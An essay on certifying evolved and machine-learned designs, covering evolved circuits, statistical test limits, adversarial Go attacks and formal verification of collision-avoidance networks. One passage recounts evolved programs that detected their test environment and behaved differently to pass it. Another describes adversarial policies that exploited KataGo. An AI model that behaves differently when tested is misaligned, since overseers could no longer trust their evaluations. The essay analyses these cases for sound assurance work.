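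They could not identify the trace itself. They ruled out several candidates, including circulating pulses and heat generated by the circuit, and guessed that some stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse. Limited access was part of the difficulty, since test equipment can reach only a small region of a chip like this one (Layzell 1998, *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’*).

### Answers without an explanation

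Because an evolved machine may have no parts with separate jobs to explain, Thompson and Layzell proposed asking narrower questions about whether the circuit was fit for use. They could answer some of these questions.

The most important question was whether the circuit might work for hours and then misbehave. Some circuits do this without any outside cause, and a search that tests each candidate for five seconds can't detect it. In the logic diagram, a high input always forces the circuit back to the same resting state, so an error in one wave should not build up over later ones. Thompson and Layzell concluded that long-term misbehaviour was highly unlikely. To reach this conclusion by testing alone, they would have had to run the circuit for as long as anyone meant to use it.

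But the argument is weaker than it looks, because the reset applies to the logic values, while the circuit stores the length of a pulse in something else. Nobody knows what that is, so nobody can show that it also resets with every wave or that it will stay the same as the chip ages.

Suppose a drone used this circuit to recognise a radio tone that orders it to return to base. From the analysis, its safety engineers would know which 32 cells to protect, that a fault elsewhere may do no harm, and roughly how long the circuit takes to respond. They would still not know how it behaves when the tone is noisy or an enemy is jamming it, because Thompson used clean square waves. As with any circuit, they would also need separate validation to establish whether returning to base is the right response to the tone.

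### Heat, cold and other chips

Some of the most useful findings required no knowledge of how the chip worked inside. With the chip at 31°C, Thompson measured its output at a range of input frequencies. The output held steady at 5 volts above 4.5 kilohertz and at 0 volts below 1.6 kilohertz, so both tones were well away from the boundary between the two outputs. The boundary moved when he warmed the chip to 43°C with a light bulb and when he cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cold evening. In the warm chip, the output for the high tone sometimes dropped briefly to 0 volts, and in the cold chip, the output for the low tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts.

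The circuit had worked perfectly over the roughly 10-degree range the chip experienced during evolution, and Thompson argued that no more could reasonably be expected. That is fair for a laboratory demonstration, but an aircraft can leave a hot runway and reach freezing air within minutes, so the result would rule the circuit out for most military uses. However, the circuit failed gradually, and an engineer could measure the temperature at which it began to fail.

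Thompson also moved the design to a different corner of the same chip. The best circuit scored about 7 percent worse there, although another member of the final population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score. After 100 more generations the population had recovered completely, but when he moved it back to the original corner, its best circuit again did worse. Retellings often merge this test with a later one on a separate chip of the same type, where performance also fell.

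Thompson's remedy was to make robustness part of the test. According to Gordon and Bentley, he evolved the final population further on five chips kept at the limits of the conditions he wanted the circuit to withstand, including temperature, supply voltage, electrical load and differences in manufacture. Some robustness evolved in four of five cases. This is encouraging, but five cases are too few to estimate reliably how often the remedy would work, and a circuit that works at the limits may still fail somewhere between them.

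In a related experiment, Thompson and Layzell again tested for robustness but also provided a 6-megahertz clock signal that the evolving circuits could use or ignore. The final circuit used it, and a standard digital simulator reproduced the circuit's behaviour exactly, which no simulation of the first circuit had done. The robustness requirement probably helped, since a circuit that has to work on different chips cannot rely on the peculiarities of one. The circuit was still unlike a human design, with many short-lived signals that a designer would normally avoid. But it was much easier to verify because engineers could study it in a simulator, where they can see every signal without disturbing it.

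Thompson (1999), in *Explorations in design space*, judged that practically useful but radically unconventional circuits were "in sight". The work stalled soon afterwards, partly because the manufacturer withdrew the chip and its successors had secret configuration formats. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, resumed it after other engineers had worked out the configuration format of a cheap modern chip. They first loaded a simple oscillator of their own design onto four chips of the same model. It ran at 9.37 to 9.91 megahertz, so even a hand-designed circuit with no clock varied by about 6 percent.

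An evolved oscillator fared much worse. It produced no output on two of three other chips and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. When Whitley and colleagues heated the original chip to 62°C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output stopped. The output returned when the chip cooled. After they refrigerated the chip at 7°C, the output took several minutes to appear. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes a repeat of Thompson's tone experiment, on the same family of chips, that again produced a working circuit.

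When auditing a crash, investigators can normally load the drone's recovered configuration file onto an identical chip and watch it run. But the behavior of a circuit like Thompson's depends on the individual chip as well as the file. If the chip from the crash is lost, a test on a replacement proves little about what the original did.

### Radio chips that nobody designed by hand

Machine-designed hardware has since become more useful but no easier to explain. At the end of 2024, engineers at Princeton University and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras published a method for designing millimetre-wave chips, which are used in fast wireless links and radar. ZME Science describes the method as "inverse design", in which the engineer states the properties the chip should have and a deep-learning program works back to a layout. According to Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird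 that 'humans cannot really understand them'*, this takes hours instead of the weeks human designers would need.

The layouts look like random blotches. Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work, said, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." Wireless Design Online (2025) and most other outlets repeated this remark, which is easy to overinterpret. The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* explains that the chips combine standard electronic circuits with electromagnetic structures such as antennas, resonators and signal splitters. The physics of these structures is well known, so an engineer who cannot say why a blotch has its shape can still calculate how radio waves will pass through it, then build the chip and measure whether they do. Nobody could check Thompson's circuit this way, because every simulation of it failed.

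Fudzilla reports that many of the program's designs did not work properly, and that Sengupta presented the method as an aid to human designers, not a replacement for them. People can identify the designs that fail without understanding why the others work, provided the simulator is accurate and somebody tests the finished chip.

Other work in the field also relies on this kind of calculation. *Surrogate-Based EM Design of RF and Microwave Components*, a systematic review from 2026, covers design methods that replace slow electromagnetic simulations with fast approximations. It found that engineers have used these methods mostly for antennas and filters, and mainly to optimise designs. A final check with the full simulation or a bench test helps catch designs that perform well only because of errors in the approximation.

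### Carrying the method over to trained networks

An analyst can freeze the units of a neural network much as Thompson froze his cells, and in some ways the work is easier. A trained controller normally runs on a digital computer, so its behavior does not depend on stray capacitance, and an analyst can read every number inside it without disturbing it, replay any flight exactly and copy the whole network to another machine.

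Larger evolved designs are much harder to take apart. Thompson's circuit had 100 cells and could distinguish two tones, and two experts needed months to explain most of it. In one corner of the circuit, cells mattered only in combination, so testing them one at a time would miss their effect. There are 4,950 pairs to test among 100 cells and almost 50 million among 10,000 units, and groups of three would add many more.

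Suppose an analyst studies the learned elevator controller, which must never command more than 10 degrees of elevator at speeds above 250 knots. She finds a unit whose output rises with airspeed. When she fixes that output at its usual value for 200 knots, the network commands 18 degrees at 300 knots instead of 9. This shows that the network limits its commands at high speed through this unit, and it gives testers a reason to check what happens when the airspeed sensor gives a false reading.

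It does not show that the limit always holds. Another group of units might override the restraint when the nose is pitching up quickly, and the analyst would find out only if she tested that case. To use her finding as certification evidence, she would have to write it as a low-level requirement, trace it to the weights that implement it, and show that nothing else in the network defeats it. Thompson and Layzell could do something like the last step for one property because a single event reset their whole circuit. A trained network may not have an equivalent event. A controller evolved as a short list of readable rules would not need this analysis.

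## Testing a design as a black box

Black-box testing means feeding inputs to a finished system and measuring its outputs without examining what happens in between. It doesn't require an explanation of the design, and in one well-documented case it was enough to put evolved hardware into space. On March 22, 2006, NASA launched the three satellites of its Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission. *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas* describes the evolutionary search that produced the satellites' radio antennas.

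Jason Lohn's group at NASA's Ames Research Center had to meet a difficult antenna specification. According to *Evolutionary design of an X-band antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission* (Lohn, Linden and colleagues, 2004), the antenna had to work over a wide band of frequencies and send a circularly polarized wave, one whose electric field rotates as it travels, over a wide beam. The group ran two evolutionary algorithms with different fitness functions. One evolved a tree of instructions for constructing an antenna, and the other evolved a list of numbers describing its shape. SpaceNews reported that the first design took about 10 hours of computing.

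The engineers built the best antenna from each algorithm and measured both. Hornby, Lohn and Linden report that both outperformed the mission contractor's hand-designed antenna. During flight-qualification testing, however, the planned orbit changed, which changed the antenna's requirements. More tests of the first two antennas could not have revealed this problem, because they met the requirements they had evolved for. The engineers made small changes to the algorithms, ran them again and had a new design in less than a month.

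Testing works well for an antenna because an antenna is a passive piece of shaped metal. It has no memory or switching parts, so its response to a signal does not depend on earlier signals. Engineers can simulate even a very odd shape, as with the Princeton radio chips. They can also turn the real antenna in a shielded room and record its signal in each direction at each frequency across its working range. A small antenna's signal varies smoothly with direction, so closely spaced measurements are unlikely to miss a fault. The main remaining risk is that launch vibration or the heat and cold of orbit will damage the metal, and engineers can test for that too.

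The elevator controller from the earlier examples has none of these advantages. Trying 100 values of each of its four inputs in every combination would take 100 million tests, and a controller with memory would also need tests on different sequences of inputs. Testers also can't assume the controller behaves smoothly between test points, because evolved rules can switch abruptly from one action to another.

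### What a clean record proves

Testers who cannot cover the whole range have to sample it. Let *p* be the unknown probability that a system fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A large *p* makes a clean record unlikely, and the usual convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would produce one less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value that survives is the 95 percent upper bound:

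(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation is good from about 100 trials upwards.

| Trials without a failure | Exact upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

For some military equipment this is enough. If an army will accept a decoy that fails in one launch out of 100, then 299 launches without a failure support that claim, even if nobody knows how the decoy works. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the army would then need about 470 launches in all. If the engineers respond to the failure by changing the design, the count restarts at zero. With a hand-written program, they might argue that a small correction leaves most of the old evidence intact. That argument is hard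 to make for an evolved controller, because another run of the search can change every number in it.

### Targets that testing cannot reach

Some aircraft systems have a much stricter target of fewer than one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that this requirement prompted their work on the limits of software testing. By the 3/*n* rule, a team would need 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years, to support such a claim. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would still take about 340 years.

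In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered failure probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion for missions of 1 to 10 hours. The easiest of these targets, one in 10 million for a one-hour mission, requires 30 million hours of testing without a failure, or about 3,400 years. They concluded that statistical methods cannot measure the reliability of life-critical software.

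Reliability growth models fit a curve to the decline in failures as programmers find and correct faults, then extend that curve into the future. Butler and Finelli found that such models do not remove the need for excessive testing. The models suit evolved designs even less, because a team that responds to each failure by running a new search is measuring a series of different designs.

The other way is to run several separately written programs and let them vote. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But a team that tried to demonstrate independence by testing would have to look for joint failures at that same tiny rate. Evolving the controllers separately would not guarantee independence, because if one simulator scored them all, each search could exploit the same simulator error.

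Johnson and Butler write in *Design for Validation* that engineers can calculate a system's reliability from that of its parts only if the reliability model contains few interacting components and their failures interact in simple ways. Thompson's tone circuit met neither condition, since even cells with no connection to the output affected the result.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, concluded that the most demanding dependability requirements are often at or beyond the limit of what anyone can achieve and demonstrate. Testing without a failure offers little reassurance. If testers treat every failure rate as equally likely beforehand and then observe *t* hours without a failure, the probability of another *s* failure-free hours is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half.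 Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, describes the levels of reliability that assessors can justify scientifically as "relatively modest".

Hand-written flight software cannot meet such a target by testing either, so assessors also rely on its requirements, reviews and traceability.

### Adding evidence from outside the tests

Conservative Bayesian inference combines such evidence with test results. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains how it works for self-driving cars. Before the tests, assessors state a failure rate *g* and their confidence θ that the true rate is below it. They may also state a rate that they are sure the system cannot beat. The method then uses the most pessimistic beliefs that fit these statements.

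Suppose the assessors want to show that a drone's failure rate is below some bound *b*, which is larger than *g*. If the tests produce no failures, the most pessimistic assumption is that a system in the good group fails at exactly *g*, while a system in the bad group fails only just more often than *b*. The good system then gets as little credit as possible for its clean record, and the bad one is as hard as possible to expose. After *n* clean hours, confidence in the bound is

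θ(1 − *g*)ⁿ / [θ(1 − *g*)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *b*)ⁿ]

Let *b* be one failure in 10,000 hours and *g* one in 100,000. Testing alone would take about 30,000 hours without a failure to reach 95 percent confidence that the rate is below *b*. If the assessors begin with 90 percent confidence that the rate is below *g*, they need only about 8,300 hours. If they begin with 50 percent, they need 32,700, slightly more than with testing alone, because the method is cautious. If they begin with 95 percent, they need no testing. Much of the final confidence therefore existed before the first flight, and an auditor should examine where it came from.

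The saving is not enough for stricter targets. With a bound of one failure in a billion hours, a *g* ten times lower and 90 percent prior confidence, the drone would still need about 830 million failure-free hours, or roughly 95,000 years.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) mentions experience with similar systems in its review of the field as one possible source of prior confidence. A manufacturer of flight computers may be able to point to earlier models that the same engineers built in the same way. What counts as similar is less clear for an evolved design, because two runs of one algorithm can produce designs with little in common, such as strings 120 and 033 in the warning-light example. A long record of safe controllers from the same algorithm and simulator would be relevant evidence, but no such public record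 exists for evolved military systems.

Assessors can sometimes assign a probability to a program having no faults, which makes a test record without failures much stronger evidence of reliability. This is reasonable for a simple program that shuts down a reactor. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) argues that nobody can expect driving software to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task. Combat flying seems at least as complex as driving.

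A more practical use of the method is to decide how quickly to put a system into service. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which operators start with limited use and expand it as safe operation strengthens the prediction for the next period. A squadron could begin with unarmed flights over an empty range. But each prediction depends on the next stage resembling the last, and combat is very different from flying over an empty range.

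### Tests that differ from the use

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that conditions occur as often in testing as they will in service. Suppose a controller always fails when ice forms on the wings, and ice forms in one test hour out of 10,000. There is a 74 percent chance that 3,000 hours of tests will include no icing. If none occurs, the team reports a failure rate below 0.1 percent per hour, which is correct for that weather. If the squadron then moves north, where ice forms in one hour out of 50, the rate rises to 2 percent, or 20 times the reported limit.

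Repeated tests can also be too similar. A thousand simulated flights with the same terrain, weather and enemy tactics are not a thousand independent trials, and they would never reveal a mistake in handling different terrain.

An evolutionary search can also select a controller that passed its tests by luck. A controller that fails in 5 percent of cases has a 0.6 percent chance of passing 100 tests. If the search tries 10,000 such controllers, each on a fresh set of 100 tests, about 59 will pass. The algorithm will favour one of these, and its owners might then claim, from the 3/*n* rule, that it fails in less than 3 percent of cases. To use the rule properly, they have to freeze the winner and test it on cases that were not used in the search.

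New test cases do not help if they come from a simulator with an error that the search has already exploited, like the hidden 10-degree limit in the elevator example. With enough computing power, testers could run a billion simulated flights without a failure, but this would show a low failure rate only for the simulated aircraft.

Selection can even produce designs that behave differently during a test. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune, Misevic et al., 2020) describes a case. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist who studies evolution, was working with self-copying programs that compete for space in a computer. For one experiment, he wanted to keep them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, he measured the new program's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the program if it was faster than its parent.

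Copying speeds stopped rising for a while, then began to rise again. The test environment supplied different inputs from the main one, and programs had evolved that stopped copying themselves when they received the test inputs. They passed the test, returned to the main population and copied themselves quickly there. Ofria changed the test inputs so that programs could no longer tell the two environments apart. Programs then evolved that used their faster method only some of the time, at random, so some still passed. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in the main population and removing the fast programs.

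Ofria deleted whatever was fast in the test, so the fast programs that survived were those that happened to be slow in the test. The programs did not intend to deceive anybody. This can happen only when test results determine which designs continue, so a single acceptance test of a frozen controller cannot cause it. But a contractor who fails an acceptance test, evolves a replacement and submits it again, perhaps dozens of times, is selecting designs by their test results as Ofria did, only more slowly.

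### An opponent who chooses the inputs

Testers calculate failure statistics as if test conditions arose by chance, but an enemy looks for conditions in which a system fails. Some of the clearest evidence of the difference comes from Go, a board game in which players place stones and capture groups of the opponent's stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, is a learned design that trained by playing against itself and is much better than any human.

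Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. They could see how KataGo's network responded to any position, but they could not read its weights. Their first opponent won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points. Training this opponent took 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo.

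The researchers then blocked this trick with a rule against early passing and trained another opponent. The new opponent found the "cyclic attack", in which KataGo's stones form a ring and KataGo fails to prevent their capture. It won all 1,048 test games when KataGo did not look ahead. KataGo can also examine future positions before each move, in steps called visits. At 4,096 visits KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans, but the attack still won 72 percent of games when KataGo used 10 million.

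Amateur players can beat the attacking program, so it does not play Go well in general. Ordinary matches against strong players would therefore not have exposed the flaw. Human experts have learned to use the attack without a computer's help, and it also works against other Go programs. These programs were trained separately but share a weakness, which is a problem for voting schemes.

KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested the result together with two other defences. One was to alternate between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The other was to replace KataGo's type of network with a transformer, a different arrangement of a network's units. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from their research institute FAR.AI, supplies one further win rate, the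 27 percent in this table:

| Version of the program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on examples | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | Same | 65,536 | 27% |
| Same | "Gift" attack, which does not use a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more examples | Larger cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Last attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
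| Same | New attacker, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Same | Same | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Adapted cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences protected well against attacks that the programs had already met, and they made new attacks harder to develop or less reliable. But each program still lost to an attacker trained specifically against it. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine-learning models, describes the same cycle in other fields, where each defence is designed against a particular attack and a new attack then gets around it. A controller in service is at a disadvantage because its design stays fixed while the enemy works on the next attack.

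In the peer-reviewed version of their study, published in April 2025, Tseng and colleagues still reported that none of the defences withstood attacks adapted to them. On its website, the KataGo project announced its first official support for transformers in July 2026 and the move of its main training run to them in August. There appears to be no published test of these networks against specially trained opponents. They are much stronger players than the earlier transformer and were trained differently, but its losses are a reason not to assume that they are safe.

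In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one (*Humans strike back*, The Korea Times, 2026). He had a two-stone head start and had studied the program for months. The report describes ordinary, careful play and doesn't mention a cyclic attack, so the match is poor evidence about whether KataGo is still vulnerable to one.

An enemy would find a combat drone harder to study than a Go program. Wang and colleagues could consult a copy of KataGo as often as they liked and replay the game exactly, while an enemy without a copy of the drone's controller would have to learn from a few encounters. But drones crash in enemy territory, and a captured controller that still runs would give the enemy roughly the same access as the researchers. An attack developed on a similar system might also work on the drone. The Go results do not predict how often a drone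 would lose, but they show that a high win rate against ordinary opponents does not guarantee a high win rate against a determined one.

### Searching for failures on purpose

Testers can use the same approach before the enemy does. In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015), Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues applied it to a prototype of a system that warns pilots when another aircraft comes too close. They ran the system in a simulator and used a search program to choose the random events, such as the other aircraft's movements, and to look for the most likely sequence that would end in a near collision. The program did not need access to the system's internal state, so the method also suits opaque designs.

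The search scores each simulated flight by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities of the events it chose, so unlikely events lower the score. If the flight ends without a failure, the search also subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance from failure. A near miss therefore scores better than a safe flight, which guides the search toward failures. Lee and colleagues used a form of tree search from the same family as KataGo's, and it found more failures, and more likely ones, than random simulation did.

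For the elevator controller, a failure would be any breach of its 10-degree limit. Suppose the search finds two ways to cause one. The first is a single faulty airspeed reading, with a probability of one in a million. The second is three gusts in a row, each with a probability of one in 20, for a combined probability of one in 8,000. The natural logarithms of the probabilities add up to −13.8 for the faulty reading and −9.0 for the gusts, so the search reports the gusts, which are more likely. An engineer can replay that flight exactly and confirm the failure without understanding the controller.

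Preferring likely events makes sense when testing for accidents but not for attacks, because an enemy can deliberately cause a false airspeed reading, however rare it is in ordinary flight. To test for attacks, testers would drop the probabilities and instead penalize actions that are expensive or difficult for the enemy.

Other methods look for many different failures instead of the most likely one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations in which a trained agent performs badly. It uses a quality-diversity algorithm, which keeps the best example it finds of each kind of situation. MADRID is faster than the method used against KataGo because it does not have to train an opponent first, and it does not depend on how the agent works inside. A varied collection of failures helps engineers see whether they share a cause.

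A search that finds a failure shows that the design can fail, provided the failure also occurs outside the simulator. A search that finds nothing is much harder to interpret. The 3/*n* rule does not apply, because the search selects its cases rather than drawing them at random from ordinary use, and a million tests without a failure may all come from the same small region of possible cases.

This happened in the Go experiments. In rounds 5, 6 and 8 of the nine rounds of training, the attackers did relatively poorly against the versions of KataGo they faced, which made those versions look robust. The ninth attacker later beat them all, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck on weak strategies. Results against the final version were equally mixed. One new attacker stopped improving after 1,401 days of computing on a single graphics processor and won only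 4 percent of games against it at 4,096 visits, but the ninth attacker won 42 percent at 65,536 visits.

A report of a search that found no failures should state the method, the computing time, the simulator and the actions open to the attacker. The testers should also run the search on a controller with a known fault, to check that the search can find it. With these details, an auditor can judge how much effort went into finding a failure and compare it with the effort an enemy could make. The auditor still cannot infer a failure rate from that effort, and any claim about untried inputs would require a proof.

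## Proving properties of a design nobody understands

Formal verification can prove that a system has a property for every input in a stated range, even if nobody can explain the design, whereas a test checks one input at a time. It needs a precise model of the system, a specification (a requirement stated precisely enough to prove) and a procedure that covers every permitted input. For example, someone who doesn't know what the NAND gate in the three-gate warning circuit is for can still prove that the light comes on exactly when the sensors disagree, by trying all four combinations of sensor readings.

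A neural network on a digital computer also has a precise model, because its weights and arithmetic define it completely. The procedure uses the finished weights, so it works equally well whether training or an evolutionary search set them. Researchers have applied similar methods to evolved fuzzy rules. This approach does not work for Thompson's tone circuit because nobody has an adequate model of it.

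### A proof small enough to do by hand

Nobody can list every possible airspeed or angle, so verification programs reason about ranges of inputs. Take a tiny network with one input *x*, two units and one output *y*:

*y* = max(0, 2*x* − 1) − max(0, *x* − 0.5)

Each max(0, …) is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a common unit that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The specification is that *y* is at most 0.6 for every *x* from 0 to 1.

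The simplest method works out the range of each part. Since 2*x* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, the first unit outputs a value between 0 and 1. The second outputs a value between 0 and 0.5. Subtracting the ranges puts *y* between −0.5 and 1, which is too loose to prove the specification. The upper bound of 1 is also unreachable, because *x* would have to be 1 in the first unit and no more than 0.5 in the second.

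Both units switch on at *x* = 0.5, so a verifier can split the problem there:

| Range of *x* | First unit | Second unit | *y* | Largest *y* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 2*x* − 1 | *x* − 0.5 | *x* − 0.5 | 0.5 |

The output never exceeds 0.5, so the specification holds. The split works only because the verifier keeps the terms in *x*, which then cancel. With plain ranges in the upper half, it would get a limit of 1 again.

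Bound propagation carries ranges, or straight lines that lie above and below each unit's output, through the network layer by layer. With well-chosen lines, this network needs no split. Over the whole range, the first unit's output is never more than *x* and the second's is never less than *x* − 0.5, so *y* is at most *x* − (*x* − 0.5), or 0.5. The line 0 is also a valid lower bound for the second unit, but it shows only that *y* ≤ *x*, and *x* can be as large as 1. Leading verifiers therefore adjust the slopes of their lines automatically to tighten the bounds.

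If the specification had been that *y* is at most 0.4, a verifier would have returned a counterexample, such as *x* = 1. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network once, while checking a proof takes much more work.

### Solvers and the cost of splitting

A solver looks for an input that breaks the specification and reports a proof if every possibility ends in a contradiction. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) built one on the simplex method, a standard way to solve sets of linear inequalities. A ReLU is not linear, but it becomes linear once the solver fixes it as on or off. Two units have four combinations, although only two can occur in the example above. A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 91 digits.

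No known method avoids this growth in every case. Katz and colleagues showed that the problem is NP-complete by rewriting a well-known family of logic puzzles as questions about ReLU networks. A method that was fast for all networks would also solve all those puzzles quickly, and nobody has found a method that does.

Many practical cases are easier. The solver in *Reluplex* first allows a unit's input and output to be inconsistent, then adjusts the values to try to repair the mismatch. It splits on a unit only after five repairs. It also keeps tightening the bounds, which often shows that a unit can only be on or only off. In the experiments, splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle all the others.

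### The collision-avoidance networks

Those experiments used ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft under development by the US Federal Aviation Administration. It advises the drone to turn left or right, either weakly (1.5 degrees a second) or strongly (3 degrees a second), or reports "clear of conflict". Its designers calculated the best advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is too large for older avionics, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020). As a possible replacement, researchers trained 45 networks to approximate the table in less than 3 megabytes.

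There is one network for each combination of the previous advisory (five options) and the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values). Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the two aircraft's speeds. It gives each of the five possible advisories a score, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

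Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties instead:

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
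| If the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
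| Three more properties about consistent advice in one region | 1 each | Proved | 83 hours |

The "weak left" counterexample confirmed a disagreement with the original table that had also appeared in simulations, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 counterexamples to the second property reflected the networks' tendency to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away, which the engineers, on reflection, found acceptable. They may well have been right, but a team could dismiss an inconvenient counterexample in the same way, so an auditor would want to know who made that judgement and why.

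*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) added proofs for 177 regions of possible inputs. In 125 of them the network never departs from the expected advice, and in the other 52 it never gives certain kinds of wrong advice. The paper proposes using such results in a proof about a complete system.

### From one decision to a whole encounter

None of these properties rules out a collision. Each covers a single piece of advice, but an encounter involves a series of decisions, and every turn changes the inputs to the next one. A proof about the whole encounter must cover both the networks and a model of how the aircraft move. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) gives such a proof for two open-source systems inspired by early versions of the ACAS X family, but not for ACAS Xu itself.

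Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, attempted it for the 45 networks by working backwards from the collisions. They counted as a collision any moment when the aircraft had lost vertical separation and were within 500 feet of each other horizontally. They then proceeded as follows:

1. Divide all such collisions into about 1.27 million groups by position, speed, heading and previous advice.
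2. For each group, calculate where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on those earlier positions and discard any where they would have given different advice.
4. Repeat from the positions that remain.

If a chain of positions traced back from a collision extends beyond 60,760 feet, where the system starts to operate, then an encounter that begins at a safe distance can end in a collision. If every chain ends before that distance, no such encounter exists. Bak and Tran rounded the networks' inputs to a grid, which left a finite number of cases, so they only had to run the networks, without analysing how they work internally.

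Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, a drone that obeyed at once and an intruder that flew straight at constant speed. Even so, their search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions happened again when they replayed them on the original networks without rounding. In one, the drone was moving away from the path of a faster aircraft coming up from behind, and the system turned the drone back into that path.

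Bak and Tran proved safety for drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, or roughly 600 to 700 knots. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases. It applies to the version with rounded inputs, and it checks for a collision only once a second. Two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second could cross the danger zone between checks, although Bak and Tran say the method could be extended to continuous time. They found another collision when using the original networks at 964 feet per second, just below the proved range.

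The researchers also ran 150 million random simulations of encounters at the same altitude. These produced about 17 collisions per 1.5 million encounters, none with a drone flying faster than 452 feet per second. The backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. A team that relied on the simulations might have concluded that faster drones were safe.

The networks were an early prototype, so the collisions are poor evidence about any finished product, but they show why a list of proved properties is not enough for approval. Some proofs are easy to apply to the real aircraft. Proving that the elevator controller stays within its 10-degree limit shows that the tail is protected, provided the limit is right. But to prove that the same controller recovers from a spin, engineers would need an accurate model of the airflow around a spinning aircraft, and any error in that model could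 invalidate the proof.

### What verifiers could do in 2026

Developers of verification programs compare them every year on shared problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent. It found proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for 1,182. Some of its results were:

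| Networks | Parameters | Problems | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Controller for taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 60 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign recognisers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
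| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifiers have improved greatly on ACAS Xu since 2017. Three of them solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds each, including the five cases that *Reluplex* could not settle that year.

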